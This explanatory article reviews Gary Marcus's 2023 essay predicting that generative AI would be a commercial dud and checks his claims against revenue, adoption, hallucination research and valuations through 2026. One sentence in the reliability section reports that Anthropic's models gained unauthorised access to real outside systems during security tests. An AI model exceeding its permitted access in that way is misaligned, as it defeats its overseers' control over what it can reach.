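# Gary Marcus's 2023 scenario of generative AI as a commercial dud

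## What did Marcus's 2023 post argue?

*What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?* is a short essay that the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published in his Substack newsletter in August 2023. Generative AI is software that produces content such as text, code or images from patterns it has learned in large amounts of data. Marcus asked what would follow for investors and governments if the technology proved a commercial dud, useful to some people but earning far too little to justify what investors had paid for it. Marcus dates the essay 12 August in a follow-up, *The Rise and Fall of ChatGPT?*, but Substack displays 13 August.

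Marcus, a New York University professor, is a critic of neural networks, the kind of software that underlies generative AI. By his own count, he had been complaining about the false statements they produce for 22 years. In May 2023 he testified before the US Senate on AI oversight. AFP later reported that he sat beside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT nine months before the essay. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that developers train at first to predict the next piece of text. It gained more than 100 million monthly users within a few months, faster than any app before it, according to Gordon (2023), in *Has the ChatGPT bubble burst?* The investment bank Goldman Sachs thought generative AI could raise the world's annual output by 7% and replace 300 million jobs, a forecast that Barker (2023), in *How Goes Technoptimism?*, set beside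 Marcus's doubts. Nvidia, which makes the chips for these models, briefly reached a valuation of $1 trillion. (A company's valuation is the total worth that its share price or latest funding round implies.)

### Revenue, customers and valuations

Marcus began by arguing that valuations were based on expectations of trillion-dollar markets, while actual revenue from generative AI was rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions. He acknowledged that revenue could grow a thousandfold but called that "mighty speculative".

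The rumour was well founded but going out of date. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI on track to generate $1B+ in annual revenue* (2023) recounts that in May 2023 the news site The Information reported annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, of "hundreds of millions" for OpenAI. Two weeks after Marcus's essay, Fortune (2023) relayed a newer figure of about $80 million a month, compared with $28 million for the whole of 2022. Dastin, Hu and Dave (2022) reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion by 2024. OpenAI was therefore well ahead of its own plan, with sales running at nearly $1 billion a year, though this was still only about a thousandth of a trillion dollars.

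Marcus did not say which trillion-dollar forecast he meant, and forecasts that summer measured different things. Bloomberg reported a forecast of $1.3 trillion in revenue by 2032, which its analysts have since raised to $2.3 trillion, according to Structured Retail Products. The original total included $247 billion for the infrastructure that trains models and $192 billion of AI-assisted advertising. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that 63 uses of the technology might add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the whole economy (Gordon and Murray, 2023), but sellers would receive only part of that. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Generative AI Software Market Forecast to Expand Near 10 Times by 2028* (2023) used a narrower count, covering 263 software companies, and forecast $36 billion by 2028. Generative AI could therefore pass $1 trillion on Bloomberg's measure even if OpenAI and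 its direct rivals collected only a small fraction of it.

Marcus expected programmers to keep paying for generative AI, because autocompletion suits their work and they know how to find and fix the mistakes. He expected the same of marketers who need a lot of copy to climb search rankings. Students would keep using the tools but had little to spend. He wrote that other customers "may lose heart quickly", and offered four pieces of evidence for this, none of them strong.

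One was a series of posts on X that morning by the venture capitalist Benedict Evans, whose disappointment Marcus treated as a possible "canary in a coal mine". Marcus added that friends of his had found ChatGPT similarly disappointing for academic research. Evans has since written about such doubts in less gloomy terms for the industry. In Mosaic Ventures' *Looking for AI use cases*, he draws an analogy with VisiCalc, the first successful computer spreadsheet. Accountants who saw it could do a week's work in an afternoon, while a lawyer might admire it but have no use for it, because lawyers needed a word processor. Similarly, a customer who gives up on a generative AI product may be waiting for a different one built on the same technology.

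He also cited a lawyer whom a judge had rebuked for relying on ChatGPT. In that case, a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca, the lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm. The judge chiefly faulted the lawyers for standing by the fake cases after opposing counsel and the court had questioned them, and he wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool. The episode is good evidence that ChatGPT fabricated sources, but much weaker evidence that lawyers would stop paying for such tools.

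The last item was a news report that use might be falling. Traffic to ChatGPT's website had dropped 9.7% in June 2023, according to estimates that Pastis (2023) cites in *ChatGPT suddenly 'isn't booming anymore,' Google A.I. researcher says*. The researcher, François Chollet, blamed the school holidays but still concluded that adoption was stagnating, because the early iPhone and Facebook had grown through their summers. But one month of visits to a website that anyone could use for free reveals very little about paying customers.

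Marcus then argued that if Evans's experience was typical, the field "at least at current valuations, could come to a fairly swift end", because coding and copywriting alone could not support those valuations. OpenAI might struggle to justify its $29 billion valuation, the top of the range at which it had sold shares in April, according to Reuters' *OpenAI closes $300 million funding round at $27 billion-$29 billion valuation* (2023). Startups worth a few billion might collapse if they kept earning only tens or hundreds of millions a year, and Microsoft and Nvidia shares might fall. He and the technology investor Roger McNamee could think of only one use that seemed economically compelling, web search, and it was hindered by hallucination, a model's habit of presenting false statements as fact. If nobody solved that problem soon, "the bubble could easily burst". A bubble is a rise in asset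 prices well beyond what later earnings can support.

Marcus says little about the difference between a trillion-dollar market and a $29 billion company. OpenAI's valuation was about 30 times its annualised revenue that August. That valuation depended on fast growth, but a few billion dollars of yearly sales might have justified it, so OpenAI could have fallen far short of a trillion dollars and still rewarded its investors.

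### Policy and artificial general intelligence

Marcus worried more about policy than about a possible crash. He thought governments were building national and global policy on the premise that generative AI would change the world. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips, and pressure to develop AI quickly was slowing rules on privacy, bias and misinformation. If the premise proved false, the result might be needless tension with China, "possibly even a war in Taiwan, over a mirage", and unprotected consumers. He added that he was not calling any particular policy wrong.

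Marcus thought the premise rested on confusing generative AI with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI at least as smart and resourceful as humans. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had recently forecast AGI in two to three years. "I seriously doubt it," Marcus wrote. His reasons were that the models hallucinated, used outside tools such as the calculation engine Wolfram Alpha unreliably, and changed their behaviour from month to month, which made them unsuitable as parts of larger systems. He argued that making models bigger had helped with some problems but not others.

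He supported this with a recent Fortune story, almost certainly *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*, by O'Brien (2023). In it, the linguist Emily Bender says of hallucination, "This isn't fixable", because a language model only produces plausible strings of words. In the same article, Altman expects the problem to be in a "much, much better place" within about two years.

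### The closing chain

Marcus ended with three linked conditionals:

1. If hallucinations are not fixable, generative AI probably will not make a trillion dollars a year.
2. If it does not make a trillion dollars a year, it probably will not have the impact people expect.
3. If it will not have that impact, perhaps the world should not be planning as though it will.

Marcus never asserts the opening "if". Elsewhere in the essay he claims only that there is no reason to expect a solution soon, which is much weaker than saying that none is possible. The two uses of "probably" also compound the uncertainty. A reader who gives each of the first two steps a 75% chance should give only about a 56% chance to both.

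Step 1 is doubtful if it means that a product must be free of error to earn a trillion dollars. Marcus's own programmers met frequent mistakes and stayed. A buyer gains from a tool when the work it saves exceeds the cost of checking its output plus the expected damage from errors that slip through:

*saving > cost of checking + (chance of a missed error × damage it does)*

Some uses can tolerate missed errors. In marketing they do little damage, and the president of Jasper, a company that sells AI writing tools, told O'Brien that hallucinations were "an added bonus" because they gave customers ideas. In a 2025 passage that the programmer Willison quotes, Evans made the point more broadly, asking where an error rate might be "a feature, not a bug".

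Marcus's worry survives this because people skip even easy checks, as the Avianca case shows. Castel found that the lawyer knew of free websites where he could look up a citation, searched for one of the cases, failed to find it and cited it anyway. Bender expects the errors that remain in better models to be more obscure and so harder to notice, which would make a miss more likely even as the total number of errors falls. Step 1 is best read as a bet that the work in which errors are easy to catch or harmless is worth much less than a trillion dollars a year. That was a fair bet in 2023, but Marcus did not estimate how large that share of work is.

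Step 2 fails as a general rule, because a technology can change the world without enriching its makers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business since the Second World War captured about 2.2% of the gains from their innovations, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). Customers get the rest because competitors copy the innovations and prices fall. At that rate, the $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion of yearly value that McKinsey estimated would leave innovators roughly $57 billion to $97 billion in extra profit. The comparison is loose because Marcus's threshold is revenue, which can be large even when profit is thin. Neumann, writing in Colossus in September 2025, expects generative AI to follow container shipping, which transformed world trade while price wars consumed the shipping lines' margins and the gains went to firms such as IKEA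 and Walmart.

There is already some evidence of this pattern for chatbots. In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis, Eggers and colleagues asked American adults how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average answer in March 2026 was $124.50, which across 115 million users comes to $172 billion a year, well above estimated American revenue from the technology. The median was only $11.40, so a minority who value the tools highly account for most of the total.

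Step 2 is stronger as part of Marcus's argument than on its own. Revenue can disappoint because rivals force prices down or because the product is too unreliable to use, and only unreliability, the cause given in step 1, limits the technology's impact. If competition keeps revenue low, investors lose their money, but governments were still right that the technology mattered. The Financial Times columnist John Thornhill made much the same reply within days of the essay. He wrote that most startups would fail and something would endure, and added, "That is why God invented bubbles." Marcus reprinted the passage.

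Step 3 barely depends on the other two. A government that is only unsure whether generative AI will transform the economy has a reason not to stake everything on it, whatever OpenAI earns.

### How firmly Marcus put his claims

The essay contains few outright predictions. Marcus was confident that programmers and copywriters would remain customers, but that their spending could not sustain the valuations, and he strongly doubted that AGI was near. He hedged nearly every claim about money with "might", "may" or "could", and made the most dramatic outcomes conditional on an "if". He wrote of the harms from mistaken policy, "It's hard to put odds on any of this". He set only one time limit of his own, "the next decade", which runs to August 2033, for whether generative AI proves as momentous as fire and electricity. He gave no date for his claims about revenue or share prices. Eleven days later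 he described the essay more boldly, as a "bet that ChatGPT will turn out to be a dud".

| Claim | How Marcus put it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers and marketers keep using generative AI | Prediction | None |
| Coding and copywriting cannot sustain 2023 valuations | Flat assertion | None |
| Other paying customers lose heart | Possibility ("may") | "Quickly" |
| Revenue stays below $1 trillion a year | Probable, if hallucinations are not fixable | None |
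| OpenAI struggles to justify $29 billion | Possibility ("could") | None |
| Rival startups collapse | Possibility, if their revenue stays in the tens or hundreds of millions | "Eventually" |
| Microsoft and Nvidia shares fall | Possibility ("might") | None |
| Hallucination remains unsolved | No reason to expect otherwise | "Soon" |
| AGI does not arrive on Amodei's schedule | Strong doubt | Mid-2026, by Amodei's forecast |
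| Generative AI changes the world less than governments assume | Possibility | August 2033 |

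## Did the customers and the revenue arrive?

Marcus wrote in August 2023 that the revenue "might never come", but it did come, late and then very fast. Anthropic took in about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to the stock market filing described in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that puts the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.24 billion, about 13 times as much as a year earlier.

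OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks and investor briefings and deserve less trust. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, almost three times what it was a year earlier.

The annualised figures for OpenAI have been less steady. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. Nine days later, Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) cut that to $50 billion. The gap came from different accounting methods, not lost sales. When a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and list Amazon's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. It had recalculated its total by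 Anthropic's method because investors wanted to compare the two companies, and the first article reported that larger figure.

OpenAI's revenue pace then stopped growing. At the end of November it was roughly $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI had hoped to reach a pace of $70 billion by the end of the year, Dina (2026) writes in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. The Journal's sources partly blame a poorly received model, and Forlini says Google's newest model is gaining users, so some of the missing growth may have gone to competitors.

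### How far short of a thousandfold?

The two companies' third quarters come to $27 billion, or $108 billion over a full year. If "hundreds of millions" in 2023 meant $500 million, revenue has grown 216-fold. The answer depends heavily on that starting figure:

| Starting revenue (a year) | Where the figure comes from | Growth to $108 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $108 million | The base that a thousandfold rise would need | 1,000-fold |
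| $200 million | Lowest reading of "hundreds of millions" | 540-fold |
| $500 million | A middle reading | 216-fold |
| $960 million | OpenAI's reported $80 million a month in August 2023 | About 112-fold |
| $1.05 billion | The same, plus Anthropic's pace in January 2024 | About 103-fold |

The last row is the fairest comparison because it has the same two companies at both ends. For Anthropic's starting figure, it uses the $87 million annual pace from January 2024, the earliest in the timeline in Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. That figure probably overstates Anthropic's sales the previous August, but this hardly matters because OpenAI accounts for most of the starting total. The companies' combined revenue has grown roughly a hundredfold in three years, and the growth would fall short of a thousandfold under any reading of "hundreds of millions".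 Anthropic alone came much closer to a thousandfold, with third-quarter revenue at an annual pace of $68 billion, about 780 times its January 2024 pace.

Marcus was right to call a thousandfold rise speculative, but the industry didn't need one to avoid being a dud by the standards of 2023. $108 billion is about a ninth of the trillion dollars a year in his closing argument. The two companies would have to grow by around 37% a year to reach the trillion by August 2033, the only deadline in the essay. Their combined revenue rose 48% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn, so that pace may not continue.

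The sum excludes the revenue of Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese developers, as well as revenue from the chips and data centres that Bloomberg's trillion-dollar forecast included, so it is a minimum for the industry's sales. But adding more companies soon means counting the same money twice. If a customer pays a software firm $20 and the firm pays $12 of it to Anthropic, the two companies report $32 of revenue from $20 of customer spending. Adding cloud companies raises the same problem, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Nolan found in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026).

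The difference in accounting methods matters less. If Anthropic's method raises OpenAI's third-quarter revenue by 40%, as it did the annualised figure, the total becomes $124 billion a year.

Some of the revenue also looks fragile. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue over the nine months, roughly $8 billion. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies.

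### Could coding carry the valuations?

Coding has come to support the valuations of 2023 almost by itself, though Marcus stated flatly that coding and copywriting could not. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carries out a software task over many steps instead of suggesting the next line. It went on general sale in mid-2025 and by February 2026 was earning at a pace of more than $2.5 billion a year, out of $14 billion for the whole company, according to Futurum Group. The data firm TickerTrends estimated Claude Code's annual pace at $15.1 billion on 10 August, as reported in 凤凰网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. That is more than half of OpenAI's 2023 valuation of $29 billion.

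Coding's full share of the two companies' sales is harder to find. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion at the end of July, according to *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. That makes Claude Code a little over a fifth of the total. Coding's true share is probably larger, because other companies pay Anthropic separately to use its models in their own coding tools, although a small part of Claude Code's use is unrelated to software.

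There is no comparable figure for OpenAI. Its coding agent, Codex, had about 20 million weekly users in August, but that number doesn't show how much they pay. The closest evidence comes from *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026), which reports a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that business customers now bring in more than half of the company's revenue. Neither company reports copywriting revenue separately.

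Marcus picked the right customers but badly underestimated what they would spend. In 2023 he was judging autocompletion, which saves programmers some typing. Employers will pay far more for agents that can take over whole tasks. This change is a fair example of Evans's point about VisiCalc.

The claim is stronger when judged against today's prices. Anthropic listed in November at $1.5 trillion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). That is about 100 times Claude Code's August revenue pace, so investors must be counting on much more than coding. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54% but also treats this as a risk, since a plateau there would shrink Anthropic's revenue before other products could replace it. TickerTrends' estimates show such a plateau in July, when Claude Code's revenue pace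 stayed between $14.3 billion and $14.5 billion for four weeks.

### Did other customers lose heart?

Businesses outside software kept signing up. In 2023 an S&P Global survey found that 28% of respondents were using AI at enterprise scale. The survey covered all kinds of AI, including older systems that detect fraud or forecast demand, so that figure overstated how far generative AI had spread.

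Official statistics start lower because they include small firms. The US Census Bureau found that just under 4% of American businesses were using AI in September 2023 and about 18% around the start of 2026, although part of that rise came from a broader survey question. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 8% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2023 and 20% in 2025. These surveys cover AI of all kinds, and they count a firm that uses it once a fortnight the same as one that has rebuilt a department around it.

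Spending is a better indication of how deeply businesses have adopted AI. More than 1,000 corporate clients each spend over $1 million a year on Claude, and businesses supply more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Office workers are also adopting tools built for programmers. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* reported that about 20% of Codex users were knowledge workers outside software development, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. They mostly used it to produce reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. OpenAI was promoting its own product, but the trend is consistent with Brockman's account of its sales.

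Consumers look much more like the students in Marcus's essay. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If businesses bring in over half of its $50 billion in revenue, everyone else brings in less than $25 billion, or under $21 a year per weekly user.

### Do the customers get their money's worth?

The best-known evidence against the technology is the claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, which NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released in the summer of 2025. The group interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. It concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return.

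The report's figures don't support the headline. For AI tools built for a specific task, 60% of organisations had evaluated one, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into production with a marked and lasting benefit. So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and 80% of all organisations never ran one. Far more organisations, about 40%, had deployed general chatbots, and employees at most of the companies were using personal chatbot accounts for work, whether or not their employer had bought any.

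Critics also objected to the small sample and to success measures that relied on what executives and users said. NANDA had a stake in the findings because it develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommended agents that learn and remember as the remedy. The study is reasonable evidence that large companies struggled to build custom tools in early 2025, but it can't establish a failure rate for generative AI.

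Evidence from 2026 is more about cost. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that 40% reported savings of less than 10% from AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Bain's summary was that "the value didn't arrive". Those savings are disappointing compared with what was promised, but 5% of a large wage bill can still exceed the price of the software, and the figure doesn't measure work that companies could not have done before. In the same article, Altman calls companies' worry about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

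Some companies have begun to limit their spending on AI. AI developers charge business customers largely by the amount of text that a model reads and writes, and an agent working for hours processes a lot of text. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* warns that Claude Code can quickly become expensive and says some organisations have already pulled back. Landymore reports that insiders at OpenAI attribute its flat autumn to customers who have not increased their spending.

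Marcus expected customers to drift away because the tools disappointed them, whereas a company that caps its bill has usually found plenty of uses but doubts that the least valuable ones are worth the price. If many customers reach that point at once, revenue still levels off. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, asks whether demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion at the end of July and averaged $68 billion over the quarter, which leaves little room for growth in August and September unless the company's method of annualising overstates the July figure.

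Firms' spending on generative AI reflects what they expect to gain from it, but few have measured the actual gain. Continued spending by customers who watch their bills is better evidence of a gain than an enthusiastic report from one pilot project, though weaker than an audited return.

### Reliability, or better ways to live with errors?

Hallucination, one of the technical faults behind Marcus's doubts, has become much less common, partly because models guess less. In September 2025 OpenAI researchers compared two of the company's smaller models on a test of short factual questions, without web search. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer the other 52%.

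The researchers argued that ordinary tests encourage hallucination. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. Training models to do well on such tests therefore teaches them to guess. Subtracting points for errors removes that incentive. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages don't show how current products perform. But the result weakens Bender's case that hallucination can't be fixed, because "I don't know" is as plausible a string of words as any other, and developers can train a model to produce it when it is unsure.

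Tool use has changed more since Marcus complained about Wolfram Alpha. A coding agent now depends on tools at nearly every step. It reads and edits a project's files, runs the program and its tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic said in May that Claude was producing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Agents can also operate ordinary software through the screen. One early tester of GPT-6.2, whom Forlini quotes, "genuinely hated" parts of the model but praised its ability to use a computer as "nuts".

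Models that use tools well can fail in ways that earlier models, which could barely use a calculator, could not. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests, Nolan reports.

Models still change as fast as they did in 2023. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Yet customers have built these models into the kind of larger systems that Marcus thought they didn't suit. PitchBook describes companies that have worked Claude Code so deeply into their compliance procedures and their automated testing and release pipelines that they would find it hard to switch. Those pipelines help make constant change tolerable because they run the same tests whichever model wrote the code, so they can catch a new version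 that breaks something. Developers can also stay on a fixed version for a while and test its replacement before they move.

So the models became more reliable, and customers also used them for work where errors are easy to catch. In the earlier inequality, an agent that runs its own tests reduces both the effort of checking and the chance of a missed error. Marcus foresaw that programmers would cope with the mistakes, but not that the software would find and fix many of them itself.

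Errors are harder to catch in work that has no automatic test, such as the contracts and market reports that office workers now ask Codex to write. Lawyers have continued to file invented citations since the Avianca ruling, and a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 court cases involving AI fabrications by the end of 2025.

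## How did the post become a bubble thesis, and did valuations collapse?

Strong sales alone do not justify a valuation, because a company's value to its shareholders depends on profit. Marcus barely discussed profit in the "Dud" essay, but over the next three years he argued that AI companies would compete away their earnings and that investors would eventually notice.

### Where the moat argument comes from

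The case depends on the idea of a moat, an advantage that stops competitors from copying a product and forcing its price down. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (13 November 2026), Marcus traced the argument to "the very next article" after the "Dud" essay. He says he warned there that everyone was using similar techniques and data, so OpenAI would lose its lead, nobody would have much of a technical moat, and price wars would leave little profit.

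Marcus's *Sitemap* lists *What exactly are the economics of AI?* directly after the essay. The piece opens by referring to what he "argued yesterday", and Bjarnason (2023) linked to it on 15 August in a blog note of the same name. So the date is right, but Marcus remembers the piece as containing more than it did. In it, he called the technology "to a large degree readily copyable" and thought it unclear whether any company had a durable moat. He did not mention price wars or similar training data, and he did not predict that OpenAI would fall behind. Doubt about a moat was one of five reasons he gave why OpenAI might struggle, alongside five reasons why it might do well. He added that many of his essays end with a high degree of certainty and that this one did not.

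The missing pieces came later. About a month afterwards, Marcus, in *Top 5 reasons OpenAI is probably not worth 90 billion dollars*, pointed out that competitors were giving models away. By March 2024, Marcus, in *It’s been a big year, GPT-4! Ten birthday observations*, was expecting price wars. In July 2024 Meta released a free model that was similar to GPT-4 on many tests, and Marcus declared that LLMs had become a commodity. He had nearly the whole argument in one paragraph by 9 November 2024, in a post that the website Mind Matters quotes. In its full form it has six steps:

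1. Developers train similar models by similar methods, so their products converge.
2. Customers can easily switch, which leaves nobody with a moat.
3. Developers cut prices to keep their customers.
4. Costs stay high because each developer must keep buying chips and training new models, so profits are thin or negative.
5. The companies depend on outside money, much of it from Nvidia, which finances firms that then buy its chips.
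6. Some investors lose confidence, money becomes scarce, and the fall in valuations frightens the rest.

Step 6 dates from August 2023, when Marcus described a "potent negative feedback spiral". Step 5 is the newest. In 2023 and 2024 Marcus treated Nvidia as a company that a crash might hurt, but by November 2026 he was also calling it the industry's "bank".

*Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) describes a Financial Times article in which Marcus compared LLM makers to airlines, which have small margins, fierce competition, high expenses and hardware they must buy from others. The economist Brad DeLong has long used the same comparison for a technology that is immensely useful to customers but hardly profitable for its sellers. But in *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, DeLong admits that he once thought the same of Google and Facebook and was "very wrong". He also complains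 that Marcus assumes LLMs are a commodity without demonstrating it.

### Do the accounts fit the argument?

In *GenAI’s day of reckoning may have come*, which mentions events from late March 2025, Marcus wrote that LLMs might become a business of $30 billion or $40 billion that cost "double or treble that to run". OpenAI and Anthropic have since exceeded that sales figure, taking in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Marcus's November 2024 claim that price wars would "keep revenue low" was therefore wrong.

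His estimate of costs has held up better, at least for OpenAI. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports OpenAI's third-quarter loss, adjusted to exclude some costs such as pay in shares. Anthropic's figures come from the stock market filing Nolan describes, and the figures for OpenAI's commitments come from Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

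| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating result | $10.9 billion loss (adjusted) | $567 million loss |
| Costs per dollar of revenue | $2.09 (adjusted) | $1.03, or about $0.85 adjusted |
| Operating result one quarter earlier | $10.1 billion loss | $974 million profit |
| Spending commitments | More than $665 billion (July) | $895.4 billion |

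OpenAI spends about twice what it takes in, as Marcus expected of the industry. If it counted sales through cloud companies as Anthropic does, the ratio would be nearer 1.8. The ratio is also improving. Landymore says revenue has risen around 50% since the second quarter, which implies that OpenAI was then spending about $2.50 for each dollar of revenue. But its loss still widened because costs grew by more dollars than sales.

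Anthropic is close to breaking even, and the reasons for its loss only partly match Marcus's mechanism. Price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, about a tenth less than it would have without them. The company mainly blames its loss on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. It also cites $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

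So far, suppliers of computing power have put more pressure on Anthropic than its competitors have. That fits the airline comparison, since airlines also suffer when fuel and aircraft are expensive, but it is a different problem from a price war. Computing power is expensive partly because so many customers want to use AI. Price competition could still get worse. Ma reports that more American companies are using cheap Chinese models, and that Microsoft was considering them as alternatives to Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

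Marcus dismisses Anthropic's one profitable quarter as the result of "tokenmaxxing", a short-lived fashion for using as much AI as possible, and heavy subsidies from Elon Musk, whose AI business was a large customer. He had made a similar argument in August, when, according to DeLong's summary, he thought the second quarter was an anomaly and that multiplying its revenue by four would overstate the trend. Revenue rose 47% the next quarter, so Marcus was wrong about sales, though the operating profit did disappear.

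Marcus has a better point about training. Some investors argue that Anthropic makes money on every token, the small unit of text that developers charge for. Marcus replies that a model loses its edge within months, so the company must keep paying to train new ones. But this objection weakens the operating result only a little, because American companies must count research and development as an expense when they incur it. Anthropic came within 3% of covering its costs with that spending included.

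Anthropic's spending commitments are more worrying. They total $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 11 years of revenue at the $81 billion annual pace that *The AI industry's week from hell* (Basu and Berkowitz, 2026) reports for October. Anthropic expects the new capacity to replace expensive short-term capacity, which would improve its margins if demand keeps growing. If demand stalls, Anthropic will still owe the money and will have to fill its data centres at whatever price customers will pay.

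### How often did Marcus call the top?

Marcus announced or anticipated the end of the generative AI boom several times before November 2026. By 23 August 2023 he was already writing of "a stunning reversal of fortune" for ChatGPT. Investors had been about to buy OpenAI shares at a valuation of $86 billion when Sam Altman was briefly removed that November, and Marcus thought they might have "dodged a bullet". OpenAI's latest reported valuation is more than 14 times as high.

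In July 2024 Marcus wrote an epitaph for the bubble, giving its dates as November 2022 to July 2024. He set his clearest deadline early the next month in *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent*, where he expected a financial collapse "likely before the end of the calendar year", but it did not happen. He also warned, in *Five reasons why OpenAI’s $150B financing might fall apart*, that the company might fail to raise money at that valuation.

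Marcus's predictions for 2025 were vaguer. In the March post, he wrote that the deflation "may have already started". In August he told Fortune (2025), "We are off the cliff", comparing the industry to the cartoon coyote who hangs in mid-air until he looks down. He was more careful in his newsletter that summer, answering the title question of *Is this the moment when the Generative AI bubble finally deflates?* with "Hard to say".

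His next call was partly right. In September 2025 he called the excitement over a contract between OpenAI and the software company Oracle "peak bubble". Oracle's shares had fallen by about 61% by 16 November 2026, according to *Game over, man?* (Marcus, 2026). But the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, kept rising to a record in October 2026, 13 months after the supposed peak. Around the start of 2026, in *The AI bubble is all over now, baby*, Marcus named 2026 as the likely year of collapse. He could therefore claim success when shares fell that autumn, and in *Game over, man?* he concluded that the bubble seemed to have popped.

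### What happened to the valuations?

None of the three companies whose valuations Marcus questioned by name in August 2023 had collapsed by the time he wrote that. OpenAI's valuation has risen 43-fold, from $29 billion to a reported $1.25 trillion. Deutscher reports that investors sent the first $11 billion of the new round on 6 November 2026, during the sell-off, so OpenAI's latest valuation is also its highest. The new money amounts to less than 1% of that valuation, so the figure reflects a small sample of opinion. Basu and Berkowitz add that OpenAI had scaled back its fundraising plans.

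Nvidia was worth about $1 trillion in August 2023 and passed $5 trillion in October 2025. It then lost more than $1 trillion between 29 October and 11 November 2026, and Marcus put its fall over six months at 29%. If that $1 trillion loss made up the whole 29% fall, Nvidia would still have been worth about $2.4 trillion, more than double its value when the essay appeared. Microsoft's value rose from about $2.4 trillion to more than $4 trillion in 2025.

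The sell-off was severe. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Basu and Berkowitz call it the worst session since April 2025. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). On 4 December the Nasdaq closed at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (2026). This was about an eighth below its record, compared with a fall of more than three quarters after the dot-com bubble.

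Several things went wrong at once, so the cause is hard to isolate. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported worries about financing and the returns on AI spending, both of which are part of Marcus's argument. Investors also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction, and voters backed local restrictions in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, and investors expected his interim successor, Colette Kress, to finance fewer customers. Basu and Berkowitz also mention fears of higher interest rates.

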